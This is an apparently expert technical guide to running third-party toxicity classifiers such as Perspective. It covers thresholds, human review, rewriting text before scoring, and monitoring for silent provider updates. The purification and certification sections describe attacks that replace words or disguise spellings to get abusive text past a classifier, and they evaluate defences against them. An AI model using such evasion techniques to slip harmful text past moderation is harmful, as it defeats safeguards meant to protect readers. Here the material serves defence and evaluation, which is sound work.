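| LFW+a | Women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a | Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
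| LFW+a | Men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| PPB | Darker-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| PPB | Men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| PPB | Everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

The method achieved much of the improvement that retraining did, using only 855 labelled photographs in the PPB experiment. But it raised the error rate for men in both test sets, more than fourfold on LFW+a. The published LFW+a figures may contain a mistake, because the rates for women and men imply an overall error of 4.9%, while the paper reports 4.1%.

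Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee that, for any group the auditor can identify, the new error rate is at most three times the old rate plus a small allowance. The guarantee is weak, since an error rate of 5% could still rise to 15%, but they expect real increases to be much smaller.

The method protects small groups less because the limit α applies to a group's average error multiplied by its share of the data. If comments about disabled people make up 2% of the sample and α is 0.01, the scores for those comments could be too high by 0.5 on average and still meet the limit. The deployer should include extra comments about small groups in its sample. It also needs group labels for some test comments to find out which groups the method helped and which it harmed. Kim and colleagues tested the method on photographs and tabular data, so its performance on toxicity scores is unknown.

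### A second classifier and the site's own rules

A site can also send each comment to a second API. If the site flags a comment when either classifier does, recall and the FPR both rise. Both fall if it requires the two to agree. Provost and Fawcett show how to compare such options by drawing all the ROC curves on one graph and taking their convex hull. A classifier whose curve never touches the hull is never the best one to use on its own, however the site weighs false positives against missed comments.

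The benefit of a second classifier depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, analysed the results of sentiment APIs from Google, Amazon and Baidu on four collections. The last two columns of the table compare how often all three were wrong with how often this would happen if their mistakes were independent, calculated by multiplying the three error rates.

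| Collection | Error rates of the three APIs | All three wrong | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| YELP | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

On WAIMAI, all three APIs misclassified the same 6.5% of the texts, which is 59% of the best API's mistakes. A company that used the best API and added either of the others could therefore correct at most 41% of those mistakes, and only if it knew which API to believe. If a person decided whenever the best two disagreed, that person would read up to 13% of the texts, and at least 6.5% of all texts would still be mislabeled because both APIs agreed on the wrong label. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the test labels.

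Updates to one API did little to reduce the shared errors. Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, but none of the 303 newly correct answers was on a text that both other APIs had got wrong. Toups and colleagues found the same pattern for speech and image APIs.

These results are from 2020 to 2022 and concern sentiment, so current moderation APIs may share fewer errors. There are still two reasons to expect some overlap: the word "gay" raised scores at all five services in the 2024 audit, and Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public data. A deployer can measure the overlap by sending a few hundred of its own labelled comments to both services and counting how many both get wrong.

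A narrower second filter may help more than another general classifier. For example, a short blocklist can catch a local slur that the first API misses. A site can also combine the attribute scores it already receives. It might flag a comment with a threat score above 0.5 but flag profanity only if the insult score is also high, so it would not flag "Damn, that's a good plan". Such rules are easy to explain and undo, but each one can cause new errors, so the site should test it on comments that were not used to write it.

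### Human review of uncertain cases

Moderators can use information that the score leaves out, but they don't have time to review every message. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, the social-engineering detector produced 5,182 flags, which would take 43 hours to review at 30 seconds each. A site can save time by sending moderators only the cases near the threshold.

The costs also determine which cases to review. Let c_R be the cost of one review, and assume for simplicity that moderators are always right. Review is then the cheapest option when

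c_R / c_FN < p < 1 − c_R / c_FP.

If either kind of error is ten times as bad as reviewing a comment, moderators should review comments whose calibrated probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.9. On a forum where 1% of comments are harmful, that range corresponds to scores from about 0.917 to 0.999 on a classifier calibrated on a balanced set. If the forum instead sent moderators everything scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, almost all of those comments would be harmless.

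Suppose the site automatically flags any of the ten invented comments that score above 0.9 and has a moderator check those between 0.6 and 0.9. She reads four comments, upholds the flags on the bus-lane insult and the threat, and clears the other two. Recall is now 75% with no false positives. The best threshold without false positives reached only 50%, so her judgement puts the site's result above the ROC hull.

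She never sees the remark about immigrants, which scored 0.22. Reviewing uncertain cases does not catch harmful comments that the classifier confidently rates as harmless, and implicit hate often falls into this group. The site can find some of these comments through reader reports and by having a moderator check a small random sample of low-scoring comments each week.

Moderators also make mistakes. The audit cites research showing bias in human moderation and reports that companies often outsource the work to people who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and see distressing material all day. A moderator who sees the score may defer to it, so hiding it until she has decided would make her decisions more useful as labels for recalibrating the classifier.

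## Changing the text before it reaches the classifier

A deployer can also change the text it sends to the classifier, while readers still see the original comment. Unlike thresholds and human review, this happens before the comment is scored. It needs only black-box access and can fix some failures that retraining would not.

### Cleaning, translating and adding context

The simplest change is to standardize characters and spelling. Software can convert full-width letters to ordinary ones, delete invisible characters and shorten "stuuupid" to "stupid". How much this helps depends on the classifier. According to *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Perspective's newer model takes characters as input instead of pieces of words from a fixed list, so unusual spellings may affect its scores less.

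Cleaning can also delete evidence of abuse. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online support for victims of technology-facilitated abuse, removed URLs, hashtags and emojis from Reddit comments before sending them to Perspective, which would have deleted any insult that consisted of an emoji or a hashtag. The study also dropped comments that were not in English or contained only punctuation, leaving 10,845 of 11,875. Spelling correction can similarly hide abuse by turning a local slur into an ordinary word. A deployer can score both the original and the cleaned text and keep the higher score, but that takes a second query and will probably cause more false positives.

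A deployer can translate text into the language the classifier handles best. Perspective might catch the Hindi insult it missed if it received an English translation that didn't soften it. The deployer would need a new threshold for translated text, because scores can drop sharply after translation, as they did for the German tweets in *Toxic Bias*.

Some comments make sense only in context. "Yes, all of them" is harmless on its own but not as an answer to "Should someone beat up these immigrants?" If the API has no separate field for context, the deployer can paste the earlier comment in front of the reply. The score then covers both, so a polite reply to an insult may get a high score because of the insult. With a language model that follows a written policy, the deployer can include the thread and ask for a verdict on the last comment only. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to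 Perspective to accept the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input, and to report when this information is missing. This information would help distinguish attacks from reclaimed slurs and from replies that oppose hate.

### Text after the first 501 characters

Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, and its published documentation omits this limit. Hartmann and colleagues take this finding from *Hacker's Paradise* (Talas and Hutchings, 2023), a study of music on a cybercrime forum. If a reader posts 900 characters about parking and then threatens the mayor, the threat has no effect on the score. Jigsaw could not have fixed this by retraining on more threats, because the model never receives that part of the comment.

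A deployer can split a long comment into overlapping pieces before it reaches the classifier. Suppose a 1,200-character comment contains a threat at characters 880 to 930. The site's software cuts the comment into three pieces, covering characters 1–500, 401–900 and 801–1,200. Because neighboring pieces share 100 characters, any passage of up to 100 characters appears whole in at least one piece. Without the overlap, a cut could divide the threat between two pieces.

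The site then has three scores, say 0.05, 0.05 and 0.92. Their average is 0.34, which hides the threat, so a site looking for abuse should use the highest score. But this makes long comments more likely to be falsely flagged. If each harmless piece independently has a 3% chance of being falsely flagged, a comment of three such pieces has a 9% chance and a comment of ten has a 26% chance. The site may therefore need a higher threshold for long comments. Splitting can also separate a quoted insult from the sentence that objects to it.

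The 501-character limit also matters for research. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) combined the replies each user had received before sending them to Perspective. If a researcher combines 100 replies of 100 characters each, the score reflects only the first five. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) compared Perspective's scores for whole documents with averages over pieces of 2,000 and 5,000 characters, and concluded that a whole document's score is inaccurate for samples later cut from it. If the limit applied, Perspective would have scored only the first quarter of even the 2,000-character pieces.

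A deployer can check any API for a limit on how much text it scores by placing the same insult at different points in a long harmless text and finding the point after which the insult no longer affects the score.

### Averaging over several rewrites

Splitting works when the classifier misses part of the text. If it reads the whole comment but reacts badly to the wording, the deployer can try other wordings. This is called test-time augmentation, and researchers have long used it for images. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, applied it to text with a language model:

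1. The language model writes four new versions of the text.
2. The fixed classifier scores the original and all four versions.
3. The software averages the five results, or takes a majority vote if the classifier returns only labels.

The method relies on the new versions keeping the meaning while changing the words that caused the error. Here is an invented example, using the harmless complaint that the news site wrongly flagged at a threshold of 0.8:

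| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| He called my mother a stupid cow and nobody removed it (original) | 0.84 |
| Someone called my mum a stupid cow and his comment is still up | 0.79 |
| Nobody took down the post calling my mother a stupid cow | 0.71 |
| He insulted my mother and the moderators did nothing | 0.50 |
| Why has nobody deleted his insult about my mother? | 0.46 |
| **Average** | **0.66** |

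The average is below 0.8, so the site posts the complaint.

O'Brien and colleagues tried two prompts with Stable Beluga 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. One asked for a paraphrase. The other, in-context rewriting, also showed the model 16 texts from the classifier's training data and asked it to write in their style, to make an unfamiliar text look like those the classifier had learned from.

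The experiments used BERT and T5 classifiers trained on Amazon reviews, reader comments from Civil Comments, and news articles. They also used Falcon, a larger language model, with labelled examples in its prompt. All three models were tested on unfamiliar texts, such as film reviews, implicit hate speech and news rewritten as social media posts. The table shows accuracy on these texts in per cent.

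| Classifier | Rewriting | Sentiment | Toxicity | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 52.1 | 53.9 | 88.6 |
| BERT | Paraphrase | 55.2 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| BERT | In-context | 57.2 | 61.1 | 89.7 |
| T5 | None | 58.1 | 58.8 | 89.0 |
| T5 | Paraphrase | 59.0 | 67.2 | 90.0 |
| T5 | In-context | 59.8 | 63.8 | 90.3 |
| Falcon | None | 46.8 | 59.1 | 25.9 |
| Falcon | Paraphrase | 45.2 | 58.9 | 27.5 |
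| Falcon | In-context | 43.8 | 58.1 | 27.8 |

In-context rewriting raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 4.48 percentage points. The paper calls it the best method overall, but its figures show a slightly larger average gain for plain paraphrasing, 4.79 points, because paraphrasing did so well on toxicity. Paraphrasing also suits API customers better because it doesn't need examples from the provider's training data, which they rarely have. The examples did little to make texts resemble the training data. On a scale where 1 means identical, the film reviews' similarity to the Amazon reviews rose only from 0.33 to 0.34.

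In these experiments, the researchers trained BERT and T5 themselves and then kept the weights fixed to simulate an API. Rewrites may affect a commercial service differently, especially if it combines several models or filters.

### Where rewriting helped less

The toxicity gains are less useful to a moderator than they look. In-context rewriting helped only with harmless texts, so it reduced false flags but did not catch more abuse. The largest of the three unfamiliar toxicity collections had 21,480 texts, of which 62% were harmless. Labeling every text harmless would therefore have scored 62%, and BERT with in-context rewriting scored about 66%. For sentiment, rewriting corrected many errors on positive and neutral texts but caused slightly more errors than it fixed on negative ones.

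Rewriting can also lower accuracy on familiar texts. In-context rewriting reduced T5's accuracy on ordinary news articles from 94.9% to 92.0%. BERT lost about one point on the same articles, though it gained three points on familiar reader comments.

Falcon got worse on sentiment and toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that larger classifiers benefit less, but Falcon is weak evidence for this because it did poorly on two of the tasks. It got 26% of the news topics right, when guessing among the four topics would give 25%, and only 17% of the familiar reader comments. A separate test with three sizes of another model, Pythia, found no clear link between size and benefit.

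Methods of changing the text that take less compute had mixed results. Inserting or replacing random words slightly lowered BERT's average accuracy. Translating a text into German and back raised average accuracy by 2.85 points and worked slightly better than in-context rewriting on toxicity.

A deployer that is already paying for a language model could also use it to classify texts directly. Stable Beluga 2 by itself classified 71.8% of the unfamiliar toxicity texts correctly, more than BERT or T5 did with its rewrites, but it did worse than they did on sentiment and news. It is an old model, and a newer one would probably be better at both rewriting and classifying, so a deployer should compare the two uses before building a rewriting system.

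To save money, the deployer can rewrite only the texts on which the classifier is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible labels. With two labels, H is highest when each has a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero when one is certain. The software rewrites a text only if H is above a limit, which the researchers chose using labelled texts of the familiar kind.

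For BERT with in-context rewriting, selective rewriting reduced the number of texts rewritten by 57.74% on average. The share still rewritten varied widely by task, from 4% of the news texts to 57% of the sentiment texts and 67% of the toxicity texts. The gain fell more on toxicity, from 7.2 to 4.5 points, than on sentiment, from 5.1 to 4.3. Selective rewriting also can't help with hateful remarks that the classifier confidently rates as harmless.

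### Blanking out words and filling them in again

Someone who wants to get a text past a classifier can change letters or words until the score falls, while people still understand the message. Purification tries to undo such changes without knowing where they are. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the following method:

1. Make several copies of the text and blank out random words in each, or insert blanks between words.
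2. Have a language model such as BERT fill each blank with a word that fits.
3. Classify all the copies and average the results.

One copy of the bus-lane comment might become "Only an ___ would believe that bus lanes ___ traffic." If the first blank replaced a disguised spelling of "idiot", the model may fill it with the normal spelling, or with a different word such as "optimist".

Li and colleagues trained the classifier and the blank-filler together as one model, which an API customer cannot do. Other methods leave the classifier unchanged. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) trained only the blank-filler, on texts from the same collection, then blanked out 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the input and took a vote. *Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) trained nothing and asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the whole text.

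All three defended a BERT classifier against an attack that replaced words with near-synonyms. The table shows the percentage of texts it still classified correctly. The undefended figures differ slightly between the papers.

| Defence | What it trains | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1–3 | 17–19 |
| Li and colleagues | Classifier and blank-filler | 51.0 | 34.9 |
| Gietz and Kalita | Blank-filler | 64.0 | 84.0 |
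| Moraffah and colleagues | Nothing | 73.5 | 81.3 |

The last row overstates what a deployer could achieve. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct label and asked for a sentence that the classifier would label that way, but a deployer that knew the correct label would not need the classifier. When Moraffah and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase, accuracy on news fell from 81.3% to 52.7%. A third prompt reached 78%. The paper presents this as the result when the label is unknown, but does not make clear whether the prompt still contained the label. The researchers also appear to have rewritten texts that had fooled the undefended classifier, so the attack was not adapted to the defence.

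Gietz and Kalita used a harder test, running new attacks against each version of their defence. Accuracy on news was 53.5% when the system returned the average of the 11 results, 69.3% when it returned each label's share of the votes, and 84.0% when it returned only the winning label. The attack searches step by step for words that lower the score, so it has almost nothing to guide it when the system returns only the winning label. Part of the 84% may therefore come from hiding the score rather than from repairing the text. A news site that shows its readers only whether a comment appears already has some of this protection.

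The same defence raised accuracy on misspelled news articles from 37.1% to 87.8%. Accuracy on unaltered articles stayed close to 96%. The film-review figures are less certain because Gietz and Kalita used only 100 reviews. None of these experiments involved toxicity classification, where a single word often determines the label.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, reviewed purification defences, which add noise to an input and then remove it, including the first two in the table. They found that nobody had tested any of these defences against an attacker who knew about the purification step and optimised against it, although researchers have done this for images. The survey also covers DiffuseDef, which removes noise from the model's internal representations instead of from the text. This requires access to the model's internals, so it would not work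 with an ordinary API.

### A guarantee for one changed word

Tests against known attacks cannot show whether an untried attack would work. Randomised smoothing can sometimes give a guarantee, because it classifies a text by majority vote over random versions of it, and the deployer knows how the software makes those versions. Gietz and Kalita adapted a proof from RanMASK, an earlier method that blanks out words without refilling them and needs a classifier trained on texts with blanked-out words.

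For each vote on a 20-word comment, for example, the software keeps six random words, blanks out the other 14, fills the blanks and classifies the result. If someone changes one word, that word stays visible in only 6/20, or 30%, of the possible versions. In the other 70%, the software blanks it out, so the classifier receives the same text as before. The change can therefore affect at most 30% of the vote.

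Suppose the label "harmful" gets at least 90% of the vote. After any change to one word, it still has at least 60%, which is a majority. This guarantee, called a certificate, covers every possible replacement for any one word in the comment. If two words change, at least one of them is visible in 52% of the versions. The label might then keep only 38% of the vote, so there is no certificate for two words.

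For a text of j words with k left visible and d changed, the general rule is

p(x) − p(x′) ≤ βΔ, with Δ = 1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k).

Here p(x) is the label's share of the vote for the original text x, p(x′) is its share for the changed text, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Δ is the chance that at least one changed word stays visible. β is the label's share of the vote among the versions of x in which at least one of those words is visible. β is at most 1, and the example uses 1. The certificate holds if p(x) − βΔ is above 0.5.

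The deployer can't run every version, so it has to estimate p(x) from a sample. If 29 random versions are all classified as "harmful", it can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 90%. With only 11 unanimous results, that lower bound would be 76%, which is too low for a certificate here.

Blanking more words can enlarge the certificate, but it leaves the classifier less text. On news, RanMASK's median certificate rose from one word to five as the share of blanked words rose from 40% to 90%, while its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.1%. Gietz and Kalita report a median of one word with 10% to 50% of the words blank, and two words with 60% or 70% blank.

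Gietz and Kalita's figures seem to be at least one word too high. With 10% of the words blank, a changed word stays visible in 90% of the versions, so only 10% of the vote is certain to stay the same. The rule therefore cannot certify even one changed word unless the software blanks out more than half the text. Gietz and Kalita estimated β instead of using its upper limit, but no correct value of β would change this requirement. Their best results against attacks came with 30% of the words blank, where the rule gives no certificate.

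A deployer should also check the proof's assumptions and limits. The proof covers replaced words but not added or deleted ones, and it requires the blank-filler to always fill the same blanks in the same way. The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a wrong label can also be certified.

For short comments, a guarantee that replacing any one word won't change the label may not be desirable. A classifier with this guarantee for "I love immigrants" would have to give "I hate immigrants" the same label.

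### Delay, price, privacy and lost insults

Perspective usually responds in about 100 milliseconds, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A language model will often take longer to write four versions of a comment. Coral's plugin skips the toxicity check after 300 milliseconds by default, so a site that added rewriting without changing this setting could post comments unchecked. It would be safer to score the original comment first and hold it for rewriting only if the score is uncertain.

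The extra queries also use up the rate limit. At one request per second, a site with 10,000 comments a day needs just under three hours to score each comment once and almost 14 hours to score each comment and four rewrites of it. Using two rewrites would reduce this to just over eight hours, and O'Brien and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first two.

If another company runs the language model, that company also receives the readers' comments. Adding context means sharing more, such as who is speaking to whom and what they said earlier. Hartmann and colleagues warn that collecting this information increases the personal data held about the people least able to bear the risk. A deployer can avoid sending comments to a second company by running the language model on its own computers, but must then pay for the hardware.

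A rewrite can also remove what the classifier should detect. "Only an idiot would believe that bus lanes cut traffic" scores 0.88. If the language model produces polite versions such as "It is naive to think that bus lanes reduce traffic", the average score might fall to 0.55, and the site would post the original insult. A commercial language model may also refuse to repeat a slur.

Dialect raises a similar problem. Using a language model to rewrite African-American English in standard English might avoid some of Perspective's false positives, but it could also change the writer's tone or meaning. A researcher comparing how people talk online would then be measuring the model's wording instead of theirs.

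Even a fluent rewrite can change the meaning of a text. Moraffah and colleagues include a news item about US consumer prices, which fell as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. In one of GPT-3.5's rewrites, prices fell because of a significant *increase* in energy costs. The classifier still labelled the item "business", so the experiment counted the rewrite as a success. A similar mistake in a hateful comment could turn an attack on a group into a defence of it.

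A deployer can reduce these risks by treating a large difference between the scores as a warning. If the original comment scores 0.88 and the rewrites score around 0.4, the software can send the comment to a moderator instead of averaging the scores. The moderator should see the original text, since that is what readers will see.

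## Monitoring a classifier that its provider can change

A deployer chooses its thresholds, calibration curve and rewriting rules to suit a classifier as it behaves at the time. If the provider later changes the classifier, those choices may stop working, and the deployer may get no warning. Suppose the news site flags 2% of comments in March and 3.5% in June. Any of these changes could explain the rise:

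- The provider has altered the model, for example by retraining it on new comments.
- The provider has altered the software around the model, such as the code that prepares the text or turns a score into a flag.
- Readers have started writing differently, perhaps because an election campaign has begun.

A rise in the flag rate doesn't by itself show whether readers have become more abusive or an update has raised every score. In the first case, the extra flags may be correct and the site needs more moderators. In the second, the site needs a higher threshold.

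### Sending the same texts again

A reference set is a fixed collection of texts that a deployer sends to the API on a schedule, say once a week. Because the texts never change, a shift in readers' habits cannot affect their scores.

| Flag rate on new comments | Scores on the reference set | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stay the same | Readers write differently |
| Changes | Change | The provider altered the model or its software, and readers may have changed too |
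| Stays the same | Change | The provider altered something, but the effects cancel out or hardly touch this site's comments |

If the reference set includes a random sample of March's comments, the site can also estimate how much of the rise came from the provider's change and how much from changes in what readers write. Suppose the classifier flagged 2% of that sample in March and flags 3.1% of it in June. The provider's change then accounts for about 1.1 points of the rise, and changes in readers' comments account for the other 0.4. The site should send these texts straight to the API, because the site's own cleaning or translation software may also have changed.

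A reference set cannot show whether a provider has changed the model or only the software around it. In *Silent Updates*, a study of how language model providers disclose changes, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out that filters, routing and hidden instructions can all alter a service whose weights stay the same. The distinction hardly matters for setting a threshold, but an auditor who wants to report the cause needs the provider's release notes.

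Version names help outsiders monitor a model, but they offer limited guarantees. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published which version each general name currently points to. None let outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one in the published safety tests. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. It still favoured graduates of elite universities, but the effect had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

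The choice of texts determines what a reference set can detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that even tiny changes to a language model can greatly alter its output on inputs where two answers are almost equally likely. Comments close to the cutoff are therefore the most useful for detecting changes in a moderation API that returns only labels. A set of only these comments would exaggerate an update's effect on ordinary traffic, so the deployer should also include a random sample. It should have people label the texts too, so that it can tell whether a change has improved the classifier.

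### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

Few of Perspective's users kept a reference set, but published datasets with old scores can serve as one. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of roughly 100,000 texts. Its creators had scored the texts before September 2020 and chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter, and 48,600 were in the bottom one.

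The dataset splits each text into a prompt and a continuation, and researchers use the prompts to test whether language models respond with toxic text. The 49% fall in toxic labels mentioned earlier is for these prompts, although the paper's counts show a fall of 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for several prompts with unusual or run-together swear words rose sharply. Even corrections make it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

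The maintainers of HELM, a public benchmark of language models, scored each model's output with Perspective when they added the model and did not update the score afterwards. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking from least to most toxic, because a model that moves up pushes others down. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, even though its text was the same.

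Published results can go out of date just as quickly. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in a paper published only months before it was rescored. This measure is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Rescoring lowered UDDIA's figure to 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the drop. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied the old figure for UDDIA could have reported an improvement of almost ten points that came entirely from the change in the API.

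Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones. For benchmarks like HELM, they recommend rescoring a control set whenever a model is added, and rescoring everything if the control set's scores change. *Whispering Experts* (2024) instead replaced Perspective with an open classifier, because Perspective did not let users stay on one version of the model.

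Retraining can also hide a real trend in social research or create a false one. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) found no trend in Perspective's scores for politicians and attributed this partly to retraining. That explanation works only if the researchers scored posts from different years at different times. Scoring ten years of posts in a single week largely avoids the problem, although the classifier may still score recent slang more accurately than old slang, or the reverse.

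### Sentiment APIs from 2020 to 2022, and later measurements

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, sent the same texts, images and recordings to commercial APIs over several years. Their three sentiment APIs, from Google, Amazon and Baidu, each received four collections of reviews in March 2020, February 2021 and May 2022. Google's and Baidu's accuracy stayed the same throughout. Amazon's did not, as these percentages show:

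| Collection | Accuracy, 2020 | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Labels that differed between two dates, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (English) | 79.1 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 11.4 |
| YELP (English) | 86.9 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 4.3 |
| WAIMAI (Chinese) | 82.4 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 5.8 |
| SHOP (Chinese) | 89.0 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 4.1 |

On IMDB's film reviews, accuracy moved by about one percentage point, while 11.4% of the labels changed. If the only possible labels are positive and negative, each change either fixes an error or creates one, so on average about 5.4% of the reviews must have gone from wrong to right and 6.0% from right to wrong. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes.

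Amazon's classifier also became more confident between two dates, by about eight percentage points on average for IMDB reviews whose labels stayed the same. A company that had a person check every review below 90% confidence would have checked fewer reviews, even though the labels were no more accurate. Chen and colleagues also note that many monitoring methods assume a fixed model and attribute every change to the incoming data, which is unsafe with a commercial API.

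These figures are more than four years old, and there seem to be no comparable measurements of sentiment APIs since then. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week from July to September 2025. The endpoint's results stayed constant between public updates, while the refusal rates of the GPT and DeepSeek chat models changed. However, the endpoint gave inconsistent decisions on 92 pages (2.95%). The study's results also include an older version of the endpoint, which may account for some or all of these inconsistencies.

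Researchers have monitored language models more closely. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They sent only the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities varied even between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches and on different hardware. To recognise an update, a deployer therefore has to know how much a service's outputs normally vary.

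### An update or ordinary variation

Tuzhykov sent all 2,332 test cases to Tuteliq's fraud and bullying API three times on 12 October 2026. All three runs used the same release, yet 74 cases (3.2%) received a different decision in at least one run. Forty-five decisions changed between the second and third runs.

He ran the cases again the next day, when the API reported a new release. The model was the same, but Tuteliq had changed the software that turns a request into the model's input and the model's output into a response. For most cases, he also specified where the conversation took place this time, so two things had changed. He sent the other 443 cases exactly as before, so they are a small reference set. The table shows how many of the decisions on those 443 cases changed.

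| Comparison | Harmful, gained a flag | Harmful, lost a flag | Harmless, gained a flag | Harmless, lost a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third runs, same release | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third run and new release | 18 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

An exact McNemar test can show whether 18 against 2 could be chance. It ignores every case whose decision stayed the same. If only random variation is at work, each remaining case is as likely to gain a flag as to lose one, like a coin toss. The probability that 20 tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 2 is

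2 × [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + C(20, 2)] / 2^20 = 422 / 1,048,576,

or about 0.0004. For the 2 and 4 changes within one release, the same calculation gives 44/64, or about 0.69. So the new release almost certainly behaved differently, while the two earlier runs give no sign of a shift.

Recall on these cases rose from 90.0% to 97.3%, which Tuzhykov attributes to the new software. The false-positive rate rose from 2.2% to 3.1%, but that could easily be chance, since there were only three new false positives and one that was corrected (p about 0.63). A deployer that saw only the decisions might well have assumed that Tuteliq had retrained the model.

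The McNemar test detects only a net shift in decisions. If an update started flagging 50 harmful cases and stopped flagging 50 others, the test would detect no shift (p = 1). The deployer should therefore also compare the total number of changed decisions with the usual number. Among the 443 cases, 24 decisions changed with the new release, compared with 7 between the two earlier runs.

Weekly testing also produces false alarms. At the common limit of p = 0.05, a deployer could expect up to 2.6 a year from a service that never changes. A limit of 0.001 reduces this to about one every 19 years, but then the test raises an alarm only if at least 11 decisions, or 2.5% of a set of 443 texts, change, all in the same direction.

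Scores can reveal smaller changes than decisions can. Chauvin and colleagues' test for language models also works for classifier scores. The deployer sends each of n texts several times on two dates, averages the scores for each text, and calculates

S = (1/n) × Σ |average on the first date − average on the second date|.

It then shuffles each text's scores between the two dates many times and recalculates S. If hardly any shuffle gives an S as large as the original, the service has probably changed.

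### A monitoring routine

The easiest precaution is for the deployer to store with every decision the release identifier, the raw score and the threshold it applied. Tuzhykov recommends recording the identifier because new releases of Tuteliq's API came out almost daily during his study. If an API reports no version, the date is the best substitute. The scores let the deployer work out later how many comments another threshold would have flagged, which it couldn't do from the flags alone.

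A weekly run of 500 reference texts takes a little over eight minutes at one request per second. If the run shows a change, the deployer should repeat it the same day to rule out a temporary fault, then remeasure the error rates on labelled comments. Facchini likewise recommends tying new audits to model changes instead of a fixed interval. If the provider offers dated versions, the deployer can stay on the old one and run the reference set on the new one before switching.

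The site cannot learn from the reference set that readers have invented a new slur. To detect one, it needs people to label fresh comments, including some that the classifier did not flag. If the site leaves 98,000 comments a week unflagged and 0.5% of them are harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain only about one of the 490 missed comments. To find more, the site can sample by score band, as it does for calibration, and combine samples from several weeks.

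Appeals provide information about false positives with little extra work, but the number of appeals alone can mislead, because more flags lead to more appeals even if the classifier is as accurate as before. If moderators uphold 20 appeals out of 1,000 flags one month and 90 out of 2,000 the next, the share of flags they overturn has risen from 2% to 4.5%, and someone should review the reversed decisions. A low share doesn't necessarily mean there are few false positives, because many people never appeal, and some don't know that they can.

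The site should also write a fallback rule before anything goes wrong. For instance, it could stop all automatic removals and send flagged comments to moderators whenever the reference-set test fails or the API stops responding. If moderators could not cope with the volume, the site could switch to a second classifier. That classifier needs its own threshold, so the site should already be scoring a sample of comments with it. The rule should also specify who may switch back and after which checks.

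### The end of Perspective

Perspective's users will need such a rule when the service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. It accepted requests for access and higher quotas until February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. Any site whose software treats a comment without a score as harmless will publish every comment unchecked from 1 January. Sites that use Coral's plugin should look at this setting first, because the plugin skips slow checks by default.

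Researchers lose a shared standard for comparing results. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for testing classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 examined Perspective itself. A developer of a new language model in 2027 will not be able to score its output the way the models in those 61 papers were scored.

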